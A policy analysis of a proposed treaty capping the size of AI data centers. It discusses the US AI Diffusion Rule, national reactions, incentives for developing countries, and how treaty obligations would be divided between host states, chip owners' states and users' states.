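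The rule also limited how much computing American and allied companies could place abroad. Its text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let a company with general approval keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing at home. An American company with one million H100-equivalents could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia and 250,000 across the middle group. It could not train its most advanced closed models in those countries without permission.

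*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the goal as keeping the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier. A fixed allowance alone would have done this as the largest sites grew. In February 2025, 50,000 H100-equivalents was a quarter of the capacity of the world's largest site, and it is now about 3 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

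CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, followed by India. Malaysia's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 MW in 2023 to about 3,500 MW in 2027. The Nusajaya site alone now has an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, far more than even an approved company from the middle group could have installed there.

### How governments reacted

Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the limit would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but would be a problem in the long term. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) also quotes Warsaw computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who took the rule to mean countries like his should forget about developing their own superintelligence.

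The rule split the European Union, placing ten members among the allies and 17 in the middle group. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17, most of them in central and eastern Europe. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned that the decision could divide the EU's single market and undermine the three countries' AI industries. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

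Other governments focused on their own access. In *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, Tan (2025), Singapore's second minister for trade, promised to help local companies apply for approved status and to make sure American cloud companies could keep operating there. Switzerland hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres* (2025) reports that Malaysia's deputy trade minister took a wait-and-see approach and said existing data centers would be unaffected. In India, unnamed officials said only that they were evaluating the impact.

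The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) blames the rule for stifling innovation, burdening companies, and harming relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Foreign complaints may therefore have contributed to the withdrawal, but the new administration also wanted to sell more American technology abroad and was rejecting its predecessor's policies. American companies had also objected, including Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

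The reactions suggest that governments care about their rank as well as their capacity. CSIS distinguishes between telling a country that it was never going to win and telling it "you are not allowed to try". But the governments that complained mostly wanted better treatment for themselves rather than an end to limits on everyone. A uniform ceiling would address much of that complaint because it would not sort countries into groups.

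The rule differed from a treaty because one country wrote it, exempted itself and asked for nobody's consent. Governments might be more receptive to a cap that also stopped Colossus 2 from growing. Because the rule never took full effect, nobody knows whether the middle group would have complied, bought chips elsewhere or developed alternatives together. CSIS thought cooperation on alternatives was a real possibility, but it expected the Trump administration to keep the rule.

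### What different countries have at stake

Countries without large sites have different reasons to care about a cap. The table compares a uniform cap at Colossus 2's current size with a lower cap that exempts existing sites.

| Main interest | Examples | Uniform ceiling of 1,246 MW | Lower limit, existing sites exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects planned | India, Brazil | Biggest plans must split | Most large plans must shrink or split |
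| Reliance on American computing | Poland, Switzerland | Little direct effect | Dependence probably lasts longer |
| Close ties to Chinese technology | Pakistan | Little direct effect | Resentment of an American privilege |
| No prospect of a large site | Estonia | Possible gain from restraint on the leaders | Smaller gain, as the leaders keep their biggest sites |

Planned sites in India and Brazil are far above the ceiling. Reliance Industries has announced a 3,000 MW campus at Jamnagar, and Scala Data Centers has proposed a 4,750 MW one in Brazil that would cost more than $90 billion. If those figures are IT power, the ceiling would require splitting Jamnagar into at least three sites and the Brazilian project into four. An exemption that covered only sites already running would exclude both.

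India used its AI summit in Delhi to propose a path between Washington and Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). A cap that the United States and China negotiated alone and presented to everyone else would fit badly with that position.

Poland and Switzerland would lose little from a cap because they have no site near it. They have more reason to worry that the US government could cut off their access to American AI, which a cap on American sites would not prevent. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the EU tech chief, responded in almost the same words as in January 2025, while the Commission warned against measures that discriminated against partners.

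Some American allies want large sites of their own but build slowly. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large data center takes about 24 months to go from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If an American and a German site were approved on the same day, the German one would open 18 months later. At the recent rate of growth, the world's largest site would become about six times bigger in that time. An exemption for existing sites would therefore favor countries that build faster.

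Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would approve one another's investments faster, cooperate on supplies such as critical minerals, and adopt common standards for reporting AI incidents. They want most AI computing to stay in democratic countries, though they say they aim to shift relative progress, not to speed up the overall buildout. Such a coalition could accept a uniform cap on site size, since its members could build many sites below it. But allies that expected the coalition to help them build would have less reason to want a treaty with China.

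Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan seems to have been objecting to American chip controls, but it could make the same complaint about a treaty that exempted American sites. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide, so for now China can offer its partners models and training more easily than the hardware for a large site.

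Estonia's electricity use averages a little under 1,000 MW, and a site like Colossus 2 would at least double it. Countries this small would give up almost nothing under a cap on site size. They might gain if it slowed a dangerous race they cannot influence, though linked sites would weaken that benefit. Yet Estonia objected to the Diffusion Rule, so negotiators shouldn't assume that a country with no plans for a giant site will be indifferent to a cap.

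### What developing countries have asked for

Developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI, not for limits on the countries that lead in it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including India and China, signed a statement that made wider access a priority. The United States and Britain did not sign. That July, the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance that addresses the needs of poorer countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing.

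At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, Xi Jinping offered member countries part of what they wanted. He proposed an open-source AI community whose members would cooperate on large language models and training programs (Raj, 2026, *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*). *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (Euronews, 2026) calls it a zone, and *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that China would take the lead. Xi's four other proposals concerned trade and investment, a cloud platform for digital skills, smart factories, and engineer training.

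According to Raj, none of the five proposals promises chips or a share of China's data centers. A free model is of limited use to a country without chips to run it. But running a model for a modest number of users takes far fewer chips than training one, so a country with a few thousand chips could benefit. If China kept releasing capable models, members of the network would have less need for large sites and might find a cap easier to accept.

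Xi also told the summit that "international rules must be written by all countries" (Xi, 2026, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*), so China would find it awkward to settle a cap with the United States and ask others to sign afterward. The United States showed little sign of interest in a cap. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development the same weekend.

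The United States is competing for many of the same countries. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, promised to help countries build "meaningful AI sovereignty". A new Tech Corps would send them up to 5,000 American volunteers and advisers over five years. The Commerce Department invited companies to submit proposals for its American AI Exports Program between April and June 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). A treaty that guaranteed countries a certain amount of computing would be a more definite offer than Xi's network or the Tech Corps.

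### What might persuade them to join

Room to grow is the easiest inducement to offer, because every uniform ceiling includes it, but it would be worth little to most countries. At Epoch AI's estimated cost, a 1,246 MW site would take about $47 billion to build and equip. India's national AI mission has 10,000 crore rupees over five years, roughly one fortieth of that amount, to support a plan for more than 10,000 chips, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). India also turned down the room to grow offered under the Montreal Protocol, and joined only after members agreed to pay for new technology.

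Guaranteed access to computing would probably matter more. The Diffusion Rule came close to offering this, since American officials would normally have approved orders up to each country's limit. Giving 100 countries 50,000 H100-equivalents each would take 5 million, about a quarter of the world's present stock but less than three months of Nvidia's 2026 output. At CSIS's estimate of roughly $1.25 billion for 50,000 H100s, the whole supply would cost about $125 billion. Members could agree on a smaller amount or have the recipients pay.

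CSIS suggested letting approved researchers from the middle group use publicly funded computing at American universities. Remote access avoids the cost of building sites, but the supplier can withdraw it at any time. A country that owns its chips is more secure, though it will still need replacements. The UAE got its chips by cutting AI ties with China and investing in American data centers, and few poor countries could meet those terms.

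Several treaty proposals include shared international laboratories. Scholefield and colleagues describe two:

- Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop models that need more than 10²³ operations of training.
- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium would do the same above 10²⁴.

Nobody else could develop models above those thresholds. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 20 minutes at 30 percent of its peak speed, so either laboratory would take over almost all serious training. Their main purpose is safety. The United States and China would have to give up far more than they would under a cap on site size.

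A more modest version would be a single site, built to the ceiling and owned jointly by many countries. If 50 countries split the $47 billion cost equally, each would pay just under $1 billion, plus its share of the running costs. They would have to agree on where to put the site, who could use it and what would happen if the host country seized it. Countries could also pool resources regionally. CSIS thought the middle group might do this to get around its chip limits.

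Nobody seems to have estimated the cost of paying countries to accept a cap. Guterres's $3 billion fund is meant for AI skills and access in general, and would pay for only about 80 MW even if all of it were spent on AI sites. But the payments could be much smaller than the cost of a large site, because most countries would not have to close or convert anything, whereas the Montreal Protocol required them to. India and Brazil would have a stronger claim to payment if a low cap blocked projects that companies had already started.

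A regular review would take little effort and would help with long-term worries like Poland's. Miotti and Wasil want members to meet at least once a year to revise their limit on training computation. The Diffusion Rule also provided for annual reviews of later allowances, but American agencies would have conducted them alone. A treaty could give every member a vote. But members might use each review to push for a higher ceiling, especially if their own companies wanted to build larger sites.

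Most countries would probably accept a uniform ceiling if it came with regular reviews and some guaranteed computing. Those terms would be better for them than the Diffusion Rule's.

### Is their consent needed at the start?

A cap near the size of today's largest sites could have most of its effect even if few countries joined. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing. They could also make it hard for other countries to build sites above the cap, because few countries make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. CSIS identifies Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the main semiconductor powers among America's allies.

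The Diffusion Rule shows how a few countries could enforce a cap on many others. It required an American license for advanced chips made with American technology, wherever they were made or shipped. A new rule could allow sales only to sites below the cap. It would also cover the Nvidia chips made in Taiwan without requiring Taiwan to join the treaty, since Taiwan is not a UN member and could hardly sign alongside China.

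The founders would still want some other governments to join early. Malaysia has the largest known site outside the United States, and inspectors could not enter it without the Malaysian government's permission. With a lower cap, the founders would need more such partners.

Leaving most countries out for long would also be risky. Governments with no say in the rules would have less reason to report smuggling or refuse an oversized project. CSIS argues that chip controls work only while the alternatives are poor and switching is more trouble than complying. If Chinese chips became plentiful, an American licensing rule would no longer be enough to enforce the cap, and China would have to apply the same condition to its own exports. The founders could reduce resentment by letting other countries join later on the same terms, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty never did for India.

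### What if a non-member offered to host larger sites?

Some developers would be interested if a country outside the treaty offered them land and power for a site above the ceiling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a data center a year sooner. A company that valued size as much as speed might pay a similar premium for a site that no treaty limited.

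The offer would be most attractive if it came from a country that builds quickly. The UAE came first among the ten countries in the Carnegie model, with an average of about 22 months from approval to operation. That ranking leaves out the Iran war, and the UAE would fall to sixth if the war delayed projects by a year and raised construction and insurance costs.

A non-member would still need chips. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a 3,000 MW site would hold about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. That is nearly eight times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled into China. Treaty members would almost certainly notice an order that large and could refuse to fill it.

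A low cap would be much easier to evade. If the limit were 100 MW, a non-member could build a site twice that size with about 236,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate. It could also gather chips that companies had already imported for smaller sites. Members could not easily take those chips back, but they could refuse to sell replacements.

A non-member that made its own advanced chips would leave the most serious gap. If China stayed out, it could build large sites at home and eventually supply chips to other countries. Brazil would need imported chips to do either, so its absence would matter much less.

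## Would the host state or the site's owner bear the treaty obligations?

A treaty on site size would bind the states that joined it, and those states would then have to pass laws that bind companies such as Oracle and G42. Negotiators would therefore have to decide which state regulates which site. The host state is the best choice for most duties, because inspectors cannot enter a site without that state's permission. The chip owner's home state should have some duties too, mainly as a check on the host.

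### Territory and nationality

A state can regulate what anyone does on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. The UAE can make rules for every data center in Abu Dhabi, and the United States can make rules for what OpenAI does there.

Enforcing a rule abroad is harder than making one. If OpenAI broke an American limit in Abu Dhabi, American officials could fine the company at home, but they could not enter the site to count its chips without the UAE's permission.

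Two states can also give one company opposite orders. In 1982 the United States barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway. The company obeyed France, and the United States cut it off from American goods until the dispute ended that November.

Nationality is a weak basis for regulating companies because they can change it. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, although Belgians owned most of its shares. By that test, an Oracle subsidiary incorporated and with its registered office in the UAE would be Emirati.

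American export rules use a stricter test. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the license requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of where it operates. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also applies the requirement to any company whose "ultimate parent company" is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese. A treaty would need a similar test for any duty that depended on who owned the chips.

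### How other treaties cover private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model, because most of the plants it monitors are ordinary private factories. Article VII requires each member to prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention bans "anywhere on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction". Members must also extend their criminal law to their citizens abroad, but this duty doesn't cover companies. If a German company owns a chemical plant in Brazil, Brazil has to declare the plant and admit the inspectors.

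The convention also sets size thresholds for private plants. For one group of widely used chemicals, a member must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. A treaty on AI sites could likewise require declarations at 100 MW and inspections at 200 MW, well below the cap.

Countries can take a long time to pass the laws needed to carry out a treaty after ratifying it. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing law until October 1998. The largest AI sites grow so fast that members should have their laws ready before a treaty capping site size takes effect.

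Nuclear safeguards, the inspections and record checks run by the IAEA, also work mainly through the host. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they cover a member's civilian nuclear material on its territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". Each government keeps national accounts of the material, and the IAEA checks them. The UAE already keeps these accounts and answers to the IAEA for the fuel at Barakah, its nuclear power plant, although the South Korean utility KEPCO owns a minority stake in the plant.

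Under nuclear safeguards agreements, responsibility for material shipped between countries passes from the exporter to the importer at an agreed point, no later than the material's arrival. One state is therefore always responsible for it, even at sea. The same rule would suit AI chips, which often go through several countries between the factory and the data center.

Space law is less clear about which state is responsible. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for private companies' activities in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", but it does not define which state is appropriate. When Rocket Lab, an American company, launches from New Zealand, both countries have a claim to that role. A later convention solves part of the problem by requiring the states involved in a launch to agree on which one will register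 the object. Negotiators could use the same solution for AI sites with ties to several countries.

### What the 2025 draft agreement requires

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts its duties on states and leaves them to regulate companies. It is much stricter than a facility cap, but it contains the most detailed rules yet published for declaring AI chips. Each member would have to do the following for every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents "within their jurisdiction":

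- Find the chips and move them into declared facilities within 120 days.
- Give the treaty's technical body a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, then update it at least every 90 days.
- Open the facilities to inspectors, who might, for example, have to be able to reach them within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.
- Give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and wait for approval.
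- Keep counting broken chips until the technical body has certified their destruction.

Companies would still own their chips, including any they had to move to a larger facility and use remotely.

Scher and colleagues cite the American laws that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol to show that states can impose such duties on private companies. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an earlier version of their work, Scher (2025) expects most companies to report their chips when the law requires it, because they usually obey the law. He thinks it would be harder for one country to check that another had enforced its reporting law.

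The draft's weakness for a site like Stargate UAE is that its list of 20 definitions omits "jurisdiction". The campus is within the UAE's jurisdiction because it is on UAE territory, but it could also fall within American jurisdiction if the chip owner were an American company. If both countries registered the campus, matching serial numbers would reveal the duplication, but if each left it to the other, nothing in the register would show that the campus was missing.

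Some hosts cannot join a treaty. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. A host outside an AI treaty could accept inspections under a similar arrangement.

### Four ways to count Stargate UAE

G42 probably owns the site's chips, and OpenAI will use them. The table assumes this, and also that both the UAE and the United States have joined the treaty. It includes national totals in case the treaty limits those as well as site size.

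| Site counts for | Who declares it | Who admits inspectors | Who orders a reduction | Whose national total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | UAE | UAE | UAE | UAE |
| Chip owner's state | UAE, or the US if G42 becomes American | The same state, but always with the UAE's permission | The same state | The same state |
| User's state | US | US, with the UAE's permission and G42's cooperation | US, by restricting OpenAI | US |
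| Both states jointly | Whichever they choose | UAE | Either | Shared, or charged to one by agreement |

Counting by host is the simplest rule, because a building has one location. Its main drawback is that the host may get little of the computing. At full size, Stargate UAE would add about 2 million H100-equivalents to the UAE's national total, a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the world's current stock, even though an American company would control most of them. If the treaty froze national totals in early December 2026, the UAE would have almost no allowance and might be unable to fill the site. A developer could also evade the rule by building in a country outside the treaty.

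Counting by chip owner would leave the UAE responsible for now, but the whole site would count toward the American total if G42 became an American company to keep its license-free access to chips. Owners could also get under the cap by splitting ownership of a site's chips. If the cap were 600 MW, and G42 and an American company each owned half the chips at the 1,000 MW site, each would be counted as having 500 MW and neither would exceed the cap.

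If a treaty assigned each site to its user's country, a site's nationality could change whenever a rental contract ended. Many sites also have several users. Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, has at least three. If they shared its 1,246 MW equally, each would have about 415 MW, and the site would comply with a 500 MW cap applied to each user's share. Inspectors would need confidential customer records to check who was using a site and how much of its capacity each user had.

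But the user rule would better show which countries' developers have the most computing power. By ChinaTalk's estimates, including chips rented abroad would raise China's total from about 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The host rule would count those rented chips toward Malaysia and other countries instead. The United Nations brief on verification warns that developers can get around location-based checks by renting data centers in other jurisdictions.

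The brief also describes a duty that could fall on users. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing would check that notice before granting access. This would work well for a limit on training runs but would do little to enforce a limit on site size.

Making two countries jointly responsible for a site can lead to miscounting and delay. If both counted the whole of a 1,000 MW site, the records would show 2,000 MW. If they split it equally, each would report 500 MW, and the site would seem to comply with a 500 MW cap despite being twice that size. Both should therefore apply the cap to the site as a whole, whatever they agree about national totals. They would also need to name one state to act first, or each could wait for the other to order a reduction.

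Which rule leaves the site uncounted depends on who joins:

| Site counts for | If only the US joins | If only the UAE joins |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Uncounted | Counted |
| Owner's state, G42 Emirati | Uncounted | Counted |
| Owner's state, G42 American | Counted | Uncounted |
| User's state | Counted | Uncounted |
| Any state with one of these links | Counted | Counted |

The last rule leaves the fewest gaps, but a member that doesn't host the site could only put pressure on its own companies. If the United States joined and the UAE did not, Washington could tell OpenAI to stop using an oversized campus there, but G42 could then look for another customer.

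If countries could choose their own counting rules, a site could go uncounted even with every country in the treaty. For a site in the UAE with an American user, the UAE might assign the site to the user's country while the United States assigned it to the host country, so neither would count it. The treaty therefore has to set the same rule for every country.

### Data embassies

Some governments are willing to let foreign law apply inside data centers in their territory. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data center in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia set up the first under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, to keep copies of important government records safe. That data center is tiny compared with a site for training AI.

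Saudi Arabia has proposed something much broader. The draft Global AI Hub Law, which it published in April 2025, would create three kinds of hub, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025):

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's |
| Extended | An outside operator | The foreign partner country's |
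| Virtual | A Saudi company serving foreign customers | That of the customers' home country |

The public consultation on the draft law closed on 14 May 2025. The draft had still not become law when CMS wrote its country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and there is no sign that Saudi Arabia has enacted it since.

One attraction of the law for Saudi Arabia was access to AI chips. Before the United States eased its export policy in May 2025, analysts and industry insiders told Computer Weekly that the law could help the country get chips that US export rules then blocked. The chips would be on Saudi soil but in a facility governed by a foreign country's law.

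Such a law could make the host rule ambiguous. If American law governed a 1,000 MW hub near Riyadh, Saudi Arabia could argue that the hub was outside its jurisdiction, while the United States could point out that it was in Saudi Arabia. Staff at a private hub would have immunities like those of diplomats, which might prevent Saudi officials from enforcing an order to shrink the hub. A hub can be a marked-off part of a larger data center, so one building could contain areas under several countries' laws.

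A real embassy remains part of the host country's territory, even though local police may not enter without permission. The treaty should likewise count a data embassy as a site in the country where it stands, whichever law applies inside. Members could also agree not to grant immunity that would keep treaty inspectors out.

Saudi Arabia would keep some control under its own draft, because its Council of Ministers could end an agreement to protect national security or if diplomatic relations broke down. That would let it close a hub in a crisis, but ending an agreement is a very blunt way to enforce a size limit. A clause on inspections and site size in each hub agreement would be better.

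### Could a foreign owner claim compensation?

Many countries have investment treaties that let a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration. A foreign owner ordered to shrink its site could argue that the host had in effect seized its property or broken promises about how it would treat the investment.

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power plants shows how expensive this can be. After the Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought an arbitration claim, Germany agreed in 2021 to pay it about €1.4 billion, as part of a €2.4 billion settlement with four companies. But governments often win when they regulate for a public purpose without singling anyone out. In 2016 arbitrators rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Uruguay's rules on cigarette packaging.

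A cap that forbade larger sites in the future would be easier for the host state to defend than an order to switch off working chips. The owner's case would be strongest if the host had invited the investment and promised in writing to leave the site alone.

At Epoch AI's estimated cost, cutting Stargate UAE from 1,000 MW to 500 MW would idle about $19 billion of buildings and equipment. The owner could probably sell or move the chips. Computing hardware makes up roughly two-thirds of a typical site's cost, so the unavoidable loss might be nearer $6 billion, plus lost income.

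The UAE may be safe from such a claim for now, because an Emirati owner could not normally use an investment treaty against its own government. If Oracle turned out to own the chips, it would still need a suitable treaty, and the United States does not seem to have one with the UAE. Oracle could hold the chips through a subsidiary in a country that does, such as Britain, but it would have to set this up before a dispute was foreseeable. Arbitrators dismissed another Philip Morris case, against Australia, because the company had reorganized to gain treaty protection after that point.

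In the United States, owners would rely on the Constitution instead. Scher and colleagues suggest the government could take private chips for public use under the Fifth Amendment if it paid compensation. An order limiting a site's size might cost the government less than taking the chips, because American courts do not treat every costly regulation as a taking.

Members could reduce the risk by agreeing that reductions required by the treaty do not give investors a claim against the host. They would have to apply this to their existing investment treaties too. A long notice period would also help, because AI chips lose value quickly and an owner could shrink a site by not replacing old ones. A uniform ceiling near the size of Colossus 2 would avoid most claims, since no running site would have to shrink.

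### Export licensing as a third route

The United States already regulates some foreign data centers without a treaty or the host's consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also covers computing provided to companies based in Macau or in other countries under American arms embargoes.

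Until then, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an official opinion from 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely did not count as an export.

The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export rules. An H100 has 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100-equivalents. These would need less than 1 MW at a site as efficient as Colossus 2. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE should have more than 300 times the threshold amount.

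Several features of the rule would be useful in a treaty:

- It adds together linked data centers that share work as a unified whole. A facility cap with this feature would be harder to evade by splitting a site.
- It covers later changes of use. If a data center starts serving a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license.
- It makes data centers check who owns and controls their customers.
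- Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or risk losing future chip supplies.

The rule would not currently restrict OpenAI's use of the Abu Dhabi campus. It could matter much more at DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, where Epoch AI has not identified who owns the chips. If a Chinese company uses American chips there above the threshold, the owner or operator may have to give US officials information that the Malaysian government does not have. Separately, new shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license. Shipments to American companies are exempt if the supplier reports them.

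The Bureau of Industry and Security also plans to watch for host governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The United States can therefore put pressure on a host government without giving it any say in the rules.

Treaty members could enforce a cap on site size in the same way, by licensing chips only for declared sites below the limit. But a license does not give inspectors the right to enter a building, and chips already installed there would keep running even if members refused the site new licenses.

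The November rule is also aimed at China, so China would hardly accept it as neutral enforcement of a shared limit. An American official could approve or refuse a license for reasons unrelated to site size. To enforce a treaty through licensing, the United States and China would need to publish the license conditions and apply them to each other's customers as well as their own.

### Which division of duties works best?

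The host state should declare each large site on its territory, admit inspectors and order any reduction needed to meet the cap. Inspections of chemical plants and nuclear material mostly work this way, and no other state can do all three without the host's help. The treaty should assign these duties by territory, except in places that another government controls, such as a military base, where that government would have the same duties.

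The chip owner's home state should report, separately from the host, large groups of chips that its companies own abroad. A company would belong to the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The home state should also forbid its companies from owning or ordering an oversized site in a country outside the treaty. Inspectors could compare the home state's report with the host's and with the chipmakers' sales records. If the host declared 250,000 chips at a site and the owner's state reported 300,000, inspectors would know to check that site.

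This check would not work at Stargate UAE while G42 remained Emirati, because both reports would come from the same government. American export records would be the best substitute. The treaty should therefore require states that export chips to report deliveries to large sites, as well as to stop supplying sites that break the cap.

If the treaty included national totals, a site's capacity should count toward the host state's total by default, since that is least likely to leave capacity uncounted. Two states could agree to move some capacity from one total to the other and record the change in a public register. The United States might, for example, agree to count the share of Stargate UAE that served OpenAI toward its own total. The cap on the site itself would stay the same.

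Host states should be able to manage the work of inspection. Epoch AI estimates that only about ten sites exceed 200 MW today, while the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Under their draft, the United States and China would pay the technical body's regular budget at first, so a host like Malaysia would mainly pay for its own officials.

Security could be a bigger concern for the UAE, because it would have to let foreigners into a site that Iran has threatened. The treaty could keep exact locations and building plans confidential, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their nuclear forces under the START I treaty of 1991. But the UAE would still have to trust every government that received them to keep them secret.

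The host would also be responsible for a site it might not fully control. If the American owner of a site in Malaysia refused to remove chips, Malaysia would be in breach of the treaty until it cut the power or seized the hardware, and it might then have to defend itself against a compensation claim. The owner's home state should therefore have to back the host's order with its own penalties. That would also prevent a repeat of the Dresser dispute, in which a company could obey one government only by defying another.
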